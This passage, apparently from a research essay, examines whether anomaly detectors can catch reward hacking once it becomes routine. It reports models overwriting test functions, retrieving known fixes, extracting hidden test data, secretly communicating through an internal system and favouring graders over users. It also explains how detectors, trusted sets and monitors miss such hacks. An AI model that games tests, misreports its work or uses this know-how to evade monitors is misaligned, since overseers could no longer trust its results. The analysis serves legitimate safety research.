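A detector that compares new outputs with trusted cases can't expose gaming that the trusted cases share. This can happen in two ways. A model may find a hack during training, earn reward for it and repeat it until it becomes part of how the model normally works, and reviewers then miss some instances when they pick the trusted set. Or every trusted outcome may be good, but the model did the job properly only because that scored well. If gaming later scores better, the model will game for the same reason.

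### How a rare hack becomes routine

The experiment in *Steering RL Training* lets us watch a hack spread. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The training environment checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which contained the test cases. If a solution defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the original. The prompt named the function but didn't explain that a solution could replace it.

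Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09 percent of its responses. In every run the researchers observed, hacked responses, which passed only their own tests, began to outnumber correct ones about 80 to 100 steps into the 200-step training. On evaluation problems after training, the model hacked 79 percent of the time. In another 14 percent of cases, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0 percent of the time.

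A starting rate of one in 1,100 gives little protection because of how the training method, GRPO, assigns credit. In this experiment, the model attempts each problem 16 times. Standard GRPO then reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If eight of the 16 attempts pass, each of those eight is one standard deviation above the average. If 15 attempts fail honestly and one passes by replacing the tests, that one is nearly four standard deviations above. At the starting rate, only about one group in 70 would contain an attempt to replace the tests, but on hard problems that attempt might well be the only one that passes.

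During evaluation, the researchers drew the function's name at random from a list of ten, and the model replaced the function under the new names too, so it had not simply memorised a line of code. Its replacements also varied. Some returned at once without testing anything, some printed the results instead of checking them, and some tested a few cases whose answers the solution had stored. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the function should raise an error if a test failed, the hacking rate after training was only about 21 percent, though they ran this version just once.

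This is a small model in an environment with a deliberate loophole. The researchers argue that developers could easily create the same loophole by defining the tests before running the model's code. Hacking can also spread beyond the environment where a model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in an environment they could exploit, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent at the end. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3 percent after training on example solutions and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

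The hacks on HumanEval worked differently from those in the training environment. This is mildly good news for anomaly detection, because even if one form of a hack has contaminated the trusted set, another form might still look unusual.

### The tolerance example with a common hack

The tolerance rule flags any separate reason whose share of the trusted set is at most ε. In the example that introduced it, four honest reasons (A, B, C and R) produced 99.5 percent of the predicted passes and tampering (T) produced 0.5 percent, so a tolerance of 1 percent caught the tampering.

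If tampering (T) produces 2 percent of the passes and the honest reasons' shares shrink in proportion, the honest reasons explain only 98 percent of the trusted set. With ε still at 1 percent, every plausibly good set must then include T. The detector therefore never flags tampering, however often it occurs in new jobs, but it still flags R, the honest correction of a compiler setting.

Raising the tolerance to 3 percent solves this with almost no downside, because no further honest reason is that rare. The table shows the results of keeping the tolerance slightly above the share of tampering as that share grows.

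| Tampering's share | A | B | C | R | Tolerance | Honest reasons flagged | Share of honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | 25% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 1% | R | 0.4% |
| 2% | 68.9% | 24.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3% | R | 0.4% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 21% | B, C and R | 30% |
| 50% | 35.2% | 12.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 51% | All four | 100% |

When tampering produces 20 percent of the passes, ε has to be at least 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, B is just common enough not to be flagged, and the detector flags 4.5 percent of the honest passes. But ARC wants ε to be larger than the share of bad reasons, and nobody would know that share to the nearest percentage point. If ε is 21 percent, the detector also flags B, so it raises a flag whenever an agent rewrites a function. It then flags about 44 percent of all predicted passes, and more than half of those flags are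 false alarms.

Once tampering exceeds about 41 percent of the trusted set, it is more common than A, the most common honest reason for passing. Any tolerance large enough to catch tampering then flags every pass, which makes the detector useless. This limit depends on how the good passes are divided among honest reasons. If one honest reason produced nearly all of them, the detector could still work with tampering in almost half of the trusted set. With many different honest reasons, it would fail at a much lower level of tampering.

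The result improves if the tampering divides into several mechanisms. The replaced test functions in *Steering RL Training* took at least six forms. If the 20 percent consisted of six equally common forms, each would account for 3.3 percent, and a tolerance of 4 percent would flag all six along with only C and R. The rule doesn't guarantee this result, since the bad reasons together still exceed ε. The result also depends on dividing tampering finely and honest work coarsely, but nobody knows in advance which is which.

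### How a routine hack gets past review

These percentages are shares of the trusted set, which can be much cleaner than the model's ordinary work. If reviewers remove every hacked job from that set, the detector will still flag gaming even when the model games its reward on most new jobs. But reviewers have to be more accurate when the model hacks more often.

Let h be the share of passing jobs that involve a hack, and m the share of those hacks that the reviewers miss. If they don't reject any honest jobs, hacks make up

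hm / (hm + 1 − h)

of the set they approve. Reviewers who miss one hack in 20 end up with a set that is 0.6 percent hacks if h is 10 percent, but 17 percent hacks if h is 80 percent. To keep the share below 1 percent, they can afford to miss about one hack in 11 in the first case and only one in about 400 in the second.

A reviewer who judges only the finished program may admit hacks to the trusted set even if they judge every program correctly. In *Steering RL Training*, 14 percent of responses solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A reviewer who ran the original tests on these programs would approve them. But the model passed because of its own test function, and a detector would learn to treat that as a normal reason for passing. Only 7 percent of responses made no attempt to replace the tests, and some of those may have been wrong, so at least two-thirds of the trained model's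 correct answers came with replaced tests. A trusted set chosen by checking answers would consist mostly of such cases.

In some runs, wrong answers that replaced the tests increasingly took the place of correct answers that did the same towards the end, so the model was unlearning how to solve the problems. A detector that had learned from the earlier correct answers to treat a pass reported by the solution's own test function as normal would accept the later wrong ones. To avoid this, reviewers would have to check how each solution passed as well as whether it works. That is easy in this environment, because anyone who knows about the loophole can search for a second test function.

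### Hacks in larger models

Developers report similar behaviour in larger models. Many of these reports concern SWE-bench, a collection of tasks in which an agent must fix real bugs in public software projects. The project's history, recorded by the program Git, may still contain the fix that human programmers made later. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked how often Qwen3-32B tried to look up these future changes during reinforcement learning, by counting commands associated with the trick. The developers then corrected the environments and report that their own model didn't hack. Counting known commands can confirm that a model has stopped using this trick, but it can't show whether the model has switched to another.

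That concern is realistic. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that agents found many new ways of hacking in the later stages of reinforcement learning. They reconnected their copy of a project to GitHub, the site that hosts the original, or downloaded its history with other tools. The developers improved their blocking software, inspected the agents' work by hand and concluded that they had effectively eliminated the hacking. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from Git and copied the code they were supposed to write from leftover build files and duplicate folders.

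In all these cases, the copied code may work perfectly. If developers choose trusted cases by whether the software works, copying will be one of the normal reasons for a pass and can account for a large share of passes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful fixes came from retrieving a known solution.

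If that judgement is right and retrieval counts as a single reason, the tolerance rule could not separate retrieval from honest work on those tasks. The honest successes together make up 37 percent, so a tolerance large enough to catch retrieval would also flag all of them.

Hacks can also go unnoticed for months. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months in 2026. They first used it to exchange messages, and later had administrator's rights. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero concludes that training reinforced this behaviour. This is plausible because OpenAI kept training the models while the hacking succeeded, but he cites no measurement of the effect.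 A trusted set drawn from those two months could have included the exploit without anyone knowing.

Evidence about a more recent model comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts any gain from a bug in the test environment or from a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

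The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But cheating appears to have affected many of the tasks that matter most to the estimate, since discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long ones. The figures also don't measure how often Sol cheats in ordinary use, and METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can change the rate.

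METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also have exposed more worrying tendencies. It would be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less often, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) A model that cheats openly on many jobs may therefore be less of a problem for someone choosing a trusted set than one that hides its cheating on fewer jobs, because reviewers can remove the hacks they see.

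It isn't clear that hacking will become more common as models improve. In Rogero's survey, some benchmarks show more hacking by more capable models, but *SpecBench* shows less. Another benchmark in the survey shows that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. That pattern would suit anomaly detection fairly well, because a trusted set of easy tasks would contain few hacks, and the hacks on hard tasks would be new to the detector.

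None of the studies described here tested a mechanistic anomaly detector on a hack that had become normal. *Steering RL Training* trained a probe on the model's activations, but used labelled examples of hacking to do so. Johnston and colleagues kept the planted errors out of their trusted set.

The test-overwriting environment would suit the missing experiment, because its hack grows from almost nothing to the usual response within 100 training steps and the original tests supply the ground truth. Researchers could build trusted sets from successive stages of training, with reviewers of varying skill, and measure when a detector stops flagging the hack. The calculations above describe only an idealised rule. A real detector might fail earlier, or might still detect a difference between honest and hacked passes that the rule ignores.

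### Good results for a bad reason

A trusted set with no hacks can still include outputs that the model produced for a bad reason, even if the model has no aims. Rogero mentions a study of networks that identified pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If doctors checked the diagnoses and kept only the correct ones, the trusted set would contain no errors, but "this scan comes from that hospital" would be among the normal reasons for diagnosing pneumonia. The network could then misdiagnose a healthy patient at the same hospital for a normal reason.

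With a coding agent, the shared reason may be the agent's aim, such as finding the easiest change that will make the tests pass. If the test files were locked on every trusted job, the easiest change would have been to repair the program. On a new job where the files are open, the same agent would edit them instead. It would choose both changes because it expected them to score well, so a detector that examined only this reason would find nothing new.

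There is some evidence that training produces models like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences change its behaviour. To measure this, they train a model on invented documents that give it one belief about those preferences, then do the same with the opposite belief and compare the resulting behaviour. A model that simply does what the user asks should behave the same under both beliefs. They checked the method on models they had trained to pursue known targets.

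They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Reward-seeking increased on some of the coding and alignment tasks during training. In their tests, models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model explicitly sets the request aside to satisfy the grader. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b on reward hacking made it seek reward more on other tasks too.

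When the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model does what the user asked, and a reviewer sees only good work. The method of Højmark and colleagues can still reveal reward-seeking because it changes the model's beliefs instead of waiting for a case where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. However, someone has to choose which preference to vary, and the result describes a model's tendency across a set of tasks, not the reason for one output. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't establish how much reward-seeking remains in the models people use.

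### Checking why an action works

Xu's answer to this problem, in his interview on AXRP, is to look at why an action leads to a good result and ignore why the model wanted one. For the coding agent, the two questions have different answers:

| | Trusted job, test files locked | New job, test files open |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent choose the change? | It expected the tests to pass | It expected the tests to pass |
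| Why do the tests pass? | The function now returns the right value | The tests now expect the wrong value |

In the notation of the tolerance rule, let f(x, a) be the predicted chance that the tests pass on job x after change a. The agent selects a, but f takes a as given, so an explanation of f can't include the agent's goal of a high score, and an explanation drawn from repairs doesn't cover an edited test.

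This reply seems right when a model gets its score in a new way, and it applies whatever the model's motives are. An agent that edits tests out of confusion would trigger the same flag as one that edits them to please its grader. But the reply fails in several situations.

This approach fails if the predictor that supplies f understands less than the agent does. Suppose an agent adds code that looks like an ordinary speed improvement but recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. If the predictor mistakes the code for a real improvement, it will predict a pass for the normal reason, and the detector will flag nothing. Search makes such errors more likely to matter. If the predictor misreads one change in 10,000, an agent that submits a random change will rarely benefit, but an agent that considers 50,000 changes will find about five that the predictor misreads.

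Xu accepts that the evaluation of an action must be, in some sense, as good as the agent's own. To explain how anyone could know that it is, he can only point back to the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Anomaly detection was meant to help solve that problem, so this part of his reply assumes progress that the method was supposed to deliver. Using the agent's own predictions would avoid a mismatch between the two evaluations, but, as Filan objects, someone would then have to find those predictions inside the network.

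The reply also fails if the predictor makes its forecast without representing what people care about. A model that predicts a teacher's marks for essays might estimate only how impressed the teacher will be. A sound argument and a confident bluff would both raise the predicted mark by impressing the teacher, so the means would be the same at the predictor's level of detail. The X-ray network is an even simpler case because it has no separate part that pursues a result. The bad reason lies on the path from the scan to the diagnosis, so there is nothing to leave out.

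Some harm doesn't affect the score. An agent might repair the function correctly but, in the same change, send the company's passwords to a stranger. The tests would pass for the normal reason, so a detector that monitored only the tests would not flag the change. The agent earned its score honestly, so this isn't reward gaming, but it limits what the reply achieves. ARC hopes that anomaly detection will also catch models that behave well until they can safely act against their developers, and checking why the tests pass isn't enough to catch those models.

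For such cases ARC relies on the argument from its paperclip example: if a decision stayed fixed on the trusted set, a change in it counts as a new mechanism. ARC also gives the example of a model that predicts the world honestly but suspects that it is living in a simulation. Its predictions are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at some crucial moment it decides that whoever runs the simulation will probably introduce an error to influence it, and it predicts accordingly. Although in a sense the model's reason was always "this is what I will observe", ARC still expects a detector to flag the change, because the simulators' supposed intentions did not affect the model's predictions on the trusted set.

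The argument works as long as the hidden aim had no influence on how the trusted outputs varied. A model that had settled on behaving well throughout training would meet this condition. The reward-seeking models that Højmark and colleagues studied may not, because their behavior depends on their estimate of what the grader prefers, and graders prefer different things on different jobs. If one grader rewards short answers and another rewards detailed ones, that estimate helps explain why the model's answers vary, even on trusted jobs where users were happy with the results, so an explanation of those jobs would have to include it. When the model later gives a false answer because it expects a grader to like it, the answer would come from a mechanism that the detector already classes as normal.

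## Using an earlier or weaker model as the reference

If a model routinely games its reward, developers could take their standard of "normal" from a model that hasn't learned to do so, such as a smaller model or the same model earlier in training. A hack would then look new no matter how often the current model used it.

### A smaller policy that people have checked

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wanted to detect misalignment when people can observe the true reward only occasionally or not at all. Given a trusted policy, which people have verified to have an acceptable but not maximal true reward, their detectors must determine whether another policy is aberrant.

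They first trained agents of many sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, the agent controls a few self-driving cars where a ramp joins a highway. One proxy there rewards average speed instead of short commutes, as in the traffic simulation of *Correlated Proxies*. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Only networks above a certain size block the ramp.

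Another environment simulates an epidemic, using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules, on a five-level scale. The true reward accounts for health, economic and political effects, but the proxy leaves out the political ones. Larger networks impose strict rules before there are many signs of infection. This keeps both hospital use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues argue that the public may not accept it.

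Five of the nine proxies led to a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the problem began when behaviour changed suddenly as networks grew, which the researchers call a phase transition. This change was hard to predict from trends among the smaller networks.

For the detection task, they estimated each policy's true reward from 5 runs in traffic or 32 in the epidemic. One author then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of other policies. Dropping the ambiguous policies left 74, of which 38 were problematic.

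The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare how likely it and the trusted policy are to take each action in the situation it has reached. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines for two sets of probabilities P and Q as

½ Σ (√p − √q)².

Suppose the trusted policy would raise, keep or lower restrictions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the unknown policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance between them is about 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. One detector scores a run by the average of these distances, a second by their range, and a third by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs.

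| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
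| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the range worked much better than the average, perhaps because the larger networks differ from the trusted one mainly at the few moments when they tighten the rules early. If so, choosing the right detector requires some idea of what the misbehaviour looks like. The tasks are also small. The epidemic task has only 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, and an AUROC of 0.88 means the detector ranked 37 of them correctly.

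None of these detectors uses the true reward, but Pan and colleagues used it to choose the reference and to produce the labels for grading the results. They picked small to medium-sized networks as trusted policies because their measurements of true reward had shown that such networks did reasonably well without hacking.

The distance between a policy and a mediocre one also doesn't show which is better. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, which were the true reward. Some agents instead exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level. Both kinds of agent presumably behave differently from a small, clumsy one, though the researchers didn't run their detectors on this game.

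In the fourth environment, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because they take the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. For a patient who cares only about the health risk, the larger networks are an improvement, so the smaller ones are a poor reference.

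### The model before reinforcement learning

These detectors compare actions, so they aren't mechanistic. With language models, researchers have also compared internals, usually with the model just before reinforcement learning as the reference. Developers already compare outputs against that model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tracking the KL divergence from it as the default check. Using this reference assumes that the earlier model doesn't game the reward and that good training won't take the model far from it.

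Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most encouraging evidence in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores the language model's answers. Miao and colleagues built a reward model, InfoRM, whose internal representation keeps mainly the information that predicts those choices. They recorded how the language model's answers from before reinforcement learning were distributed in this representation, then calculated each later answer's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that distribution. They flagged an answer if it lay further out than 99 percent of the earlier answers should.

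The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far outside the earlier distribution, while other answers from the same trained models stayed close to it. Hacked answers can therefore be distinguishable from the changes that ordinary learning causes.

However, the success depends on the representation Miao and colleagues used, which came from the reward model, not the model that wrote the answers, and was learned from human preferences. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking. GPT-4 also worked from a list of known hacks, such as excessive caution and repetition. The detector needed no labelled hacks, but it measured distance in a space shaped by people's judgements of good answers.

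Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare the two models' weights directly. For a given weight matrix, they calculate

ΔW = W_after − W_before = UΣVᵀ.

This factorisation lists the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, from largest change to smallest. The method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It records how closely the model's activations line up with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any input whose alignment with a direction falls outside the recorded range. On models with planted backdoors, it flagged 93 to 100 percent of the outputs that used the backdoor, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs.

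The same comparison also finds harmless changes. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to publicly released chat models, they found directions for solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. WeightWatch can identify what training added, but somebody still has to decide which additions the developers wanted.

WeightWatch also has trouble with common hacks. After each flag, it widens the range to include the new value, so the detection rates above are for a backdoor's first appearance. This updating limits false alarms. The nth ordinary input has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same for a new minimum, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. But if an agent used the same hack on every tenth job, the first few flags could widen the range enough that later uses fall inside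 it.

Skills that a model properly learned can look new in the same way. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of training on mathematics. They weren't studying hacks. Most of the change was in about ten features, and those that grew stronger mainly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols that mark off formulas. When the researchers artificially added the strengthened features to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the trained model's 17.5 percent. A detector that used the original model as its reference might therefore flag an answer because it was neatly laid out.

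Another of their results suggests the opposite failure. A related model got 29 problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the earlier model, it solved all 29 at least once. Training had mostly increased how often the model did what it could already do.

If hacks develop in the same way, the earlier model already contains them. The model in *Steering RL Training*, for instance, occasionally tried to replace the test function before any training. A detector that only checks whether the earlier model has the same mechanism would accept this hack. A detector based on the tolerance rule could still flag it, because the hack would account for only a tiny share of the earlier model's successes.

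Using an earlier or weaker model as the reference doesn't help if the gaming is common from the start. Johnston and colleagues mention that leading language models develop a tendency to flatter during fine-tuning, perhaps because flattery influences supervisors without their noticing. If that fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, the reference model would already tend to flatter.

### Matching features between models

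Comparing mechanisms across two models also requires knowing which features correspond. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, but the numbering of its features is arbitrary, so if they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 100 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 100 at the next. Du and colleagues therefore train a single autoencoder on activations from every checkpoint.

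A crosscoder learns two directions for each feature, one per model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can make a shared concept look new to the later model, and either could cause a false alarm. The crosscoder may shrink the earlier model's direction to zero even though that model uses the concept, or it may represent the concept with one feature in the later model and a combination of other features in the earlier one.

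Even a real difference between models isn't necessarily a fault. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature exclusive to a Qwen model that controls its agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one exclusive to a Llama model that controls its American exceptionalism. If either model were the reference, the other's feature would count as the anomaly.

Broad concepts may be easier to match across models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared three versions of each of two small language models: the original, one trained on programming problems without a loophole, and one trained while it was allowed to rewrite the tests. In each version, they looked for a direction that represents taking illegitimate shortcuts. The trained versions' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's, where 1 means identical.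 Activity along this direction separated hacked attempts from others with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for unrelated properties such as verbosity scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

This is strong evidence that an internal signal of hacking can survive training. But Wu and Tang found the direction using 60 pairs of sentences that contrast shortcuts with honest work. One sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric rewards closures. Wu and Tang kept programming out of the sentences but still had to describe gaming. *IR³* (2026) also relies on people to recognise gaming. It reconstructs a reward function and splits it into readable features, which auditors can link to known hacks.

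### A checkpoint from before the hack

A checkpoint saved shortly before the hack appeared would have most of the final model's skills, so less of the final model's honest work would look new. This assumes that training had a clean period and that somebody can tell when it ended.

An earlier checkpoint can sometimes serve as a good reference. When Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned their models with planted errors, the models often learned to answer correctly first and to imitate Bob's mistakes later. An early checkpoint would have worked there, but the researchers could have picked it out because they knew which answers were Bob's.

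The models that Wu and Tang trained, by contrast, tried to hack from the start. During roughly the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most of these failed because the new tests included cases that the model's own solution couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass, and hacking became the dominant behavior. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model.

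A developer who looked only for successful hacks would find few before step 25 and might choose the checkpoint at step 5, when the model was often trying to cheat. To know that step 20 would be better, the developer would have to recognise the failed rewrites as attempted hacks.

Developers also can't rely on a fixed schedule. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking doesn't by itself determine when hacking becomes dominant, and that the timing varies substantially even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts the median onset for a new recipe with a relative error of 11.3 percent, but any single run could still differ from the median. The method also applies only to hacks that developers can already detect.

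Finding the onset after the fact is also difficult. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several detection systems on six controlled training runs, using privileged information to establish when hacking began. General-purpose AI agents often recognised that hacking was present, but some dated its start too early because of superficial signs, and others dated it too late, after the shortcut was widespread. Dating it too late is more dangerous here because it lets hacks into the reference.

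Choosing a checkpoint from "before the hack" therefore requires a judgement about which behaviour counts as a hack. A developer can choose a very early checkpoint to be safe, but then more of the skills the model has learned since will look suspicious. The developer also can't know when a hack began if nobody has noticed it.

### A clean set run through the current model

Developers can avoid having to match features between models by keeping a fixed set of clean cases and running it through the current model. Both sides of the comparison then come from the same network. Johnston and colleagues did this with their trusted prompts.

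The approach assumes that the current model still handles the old cases honestly. That was true of the models with planted errors, because those errors depended on a name in the prompt. But a model trained in an environment with a loophole may use it everywhere. In *Steering RL Training*, for instance, the trained model often replaced the tests even on problems it had solved.

If developers keep only the prompts and have the current model answer them again, they have to review the new answers. They could instead keep the old, honest answers and record the model's activations as it reads them. But the model may process solutions it reads quite differently from solutions it produces, and the recorded activations would then be a poor reference for its normal work.

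### Checking training signals as they arrive

Developers could also try to keep a hack from becoming normal by filtering training signals, as Johnston and colleagues propose. A detector has the best chance of flagging a hack as unusual when it first earns reward, because it is often still rare then.

But the detector has to catch nearly all the early cases. Wu and Tang trained each model on 51,200 attempts. If 0.09 percent of these were hacks, the starting rate in *Steering RL Training*, there would be about 46. A detector that caught nine in ten would miss about five, and training could reinforce each of those strongly. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also discard about 500 honest attempts.

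Even perfect detection may not be enough if developers only discard what they catch. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model has to find a number within an interval and earns more reward the fewer guesses it needs. A file contains the answer, but the instructions forbid the model to read it. Discarding every attempt that read the file didn't reliably prevent the hack, perhaps because a discarded attempt doesn't teach the model to avoid it. Penalising an internal signal instead suppressed the hack within about ten updates, and the honest success rate reached 96 to 98 percent.

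The "honest" way to earn full reward in this game was to learn that the answer is always the lowest number in the interval. Someone who designed the game to teach searching might call that a hack too.

Wu and Tang also used their internal signal during training, to reduce the credit for attempts with a high shortcut score. (They say they took the score from the end of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the published description seems to omit something.) One model's hacking rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and the other's from 78.9 to 15.1 percent. A penalty based on another language model's judgement did almost as well, with rates of 31.6 and 23.6 percent.

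Partial detection can also change which hacks a model learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses environments where only some hacks are detectable. When the researchers penalised those hacks, the models ended up using the undetectable ones at a high rate. Pan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a policy will optimise against an anomaly detector included in its training objective, so the detector has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Training against a detector may therefore leave developers with a model whose remaining hacks are the ones the detector can't find.

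## What has to be decided after a flag

A flag shows that an output is different but not whether it is bad, so developers have to decide what to do next. They can block the output, investigate it, discard it from training, penalise it or retrain the model on it. Each option requires different knowledge.

### How many flags are gaming

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 involve gaming. A detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495. It therefore raises 585 flags, and the share that are gaming is

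90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent.

The detector is still informative. Before the check, any output had a 1 percent chance of being gaming. A flag raises that chance to 15 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1 percent, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs are gaming. But a flag is not proof, because about 85 percent of flagged outputs are not gaming.

These shares depend heavily on how common gaming is. If half of the outputs were gaming, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its flags would be correct. The false alarms tend to fall on honest outputs that succeeded in an unfamiliar way, which may include some of the most useful ones.

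### Choosing a threshold

Let M be the cost of missing a case of gaming and F the cost of blocking an honest output. If an output has a probability p of being gaming, blocking it is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

For the 585 flagged outputs taken together, this means a missed case has to be more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Measurements from a real monitor show how much the choice matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a deception probe at three thresholds on answers to programming problems. The table applies their rates to the same 10,000 outputs.

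| Threshold | Hacks caught, of 100 | Honest outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Cheapest option if a missed hack costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 | 79 | 6 to 23 times as much as a false alarm |
| Medium | 51 | 950 | 23 to 80 times as much |
| Loose | 88 | 3,930 | 80 to 500 times as much |

If a missed hack is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to ignore this probe. If it is more than about 500 times as bad, it is better to block everything.

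Analysing the network cannot supply this ratio. A company might tolerate many missed hacks in a tool that writes practice quizzes but very few in one that calculates drug doses. Choosing the ratio is a value judgement, though a fairly coarse one, because it requires comparing only two kinds of mistake, not ranking every possible outcome.

Developers also need to know how many hacks each threshold would catch, and they can't learn this from trusted cases alone. They can use trusted cases to estimate the false-alarm rate, but that estimate may not hold on other data. Wong and colleagues chose the medium and loose thresholds to give false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 percent on the probe's own validation data. On the programming answers, the rates were 9.6 and 39.7 percent.

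### Blocking without a verdict

Developers can block outputs even if nobody can tell which ones are good. The conservative policy is to treat every anomaly as bad. In the vault example, ARC would accept a plan only if the diamond appears safe and there is no plausible abnormal reason for it to appear so. Of the 10,000 outputs, this policy blocks 90 cases of gaming and 495 honest outputs without anyone having to inspect them.

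The policy gives up successes that come about in new ways, such as an unfamiliar defence against a robber. ARC argues that a system restricted this way could still be very capable. It might often use solutions that no person could understand, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera through the usual mechanism. Its remaining capability would depend on how its reasoning is organised.

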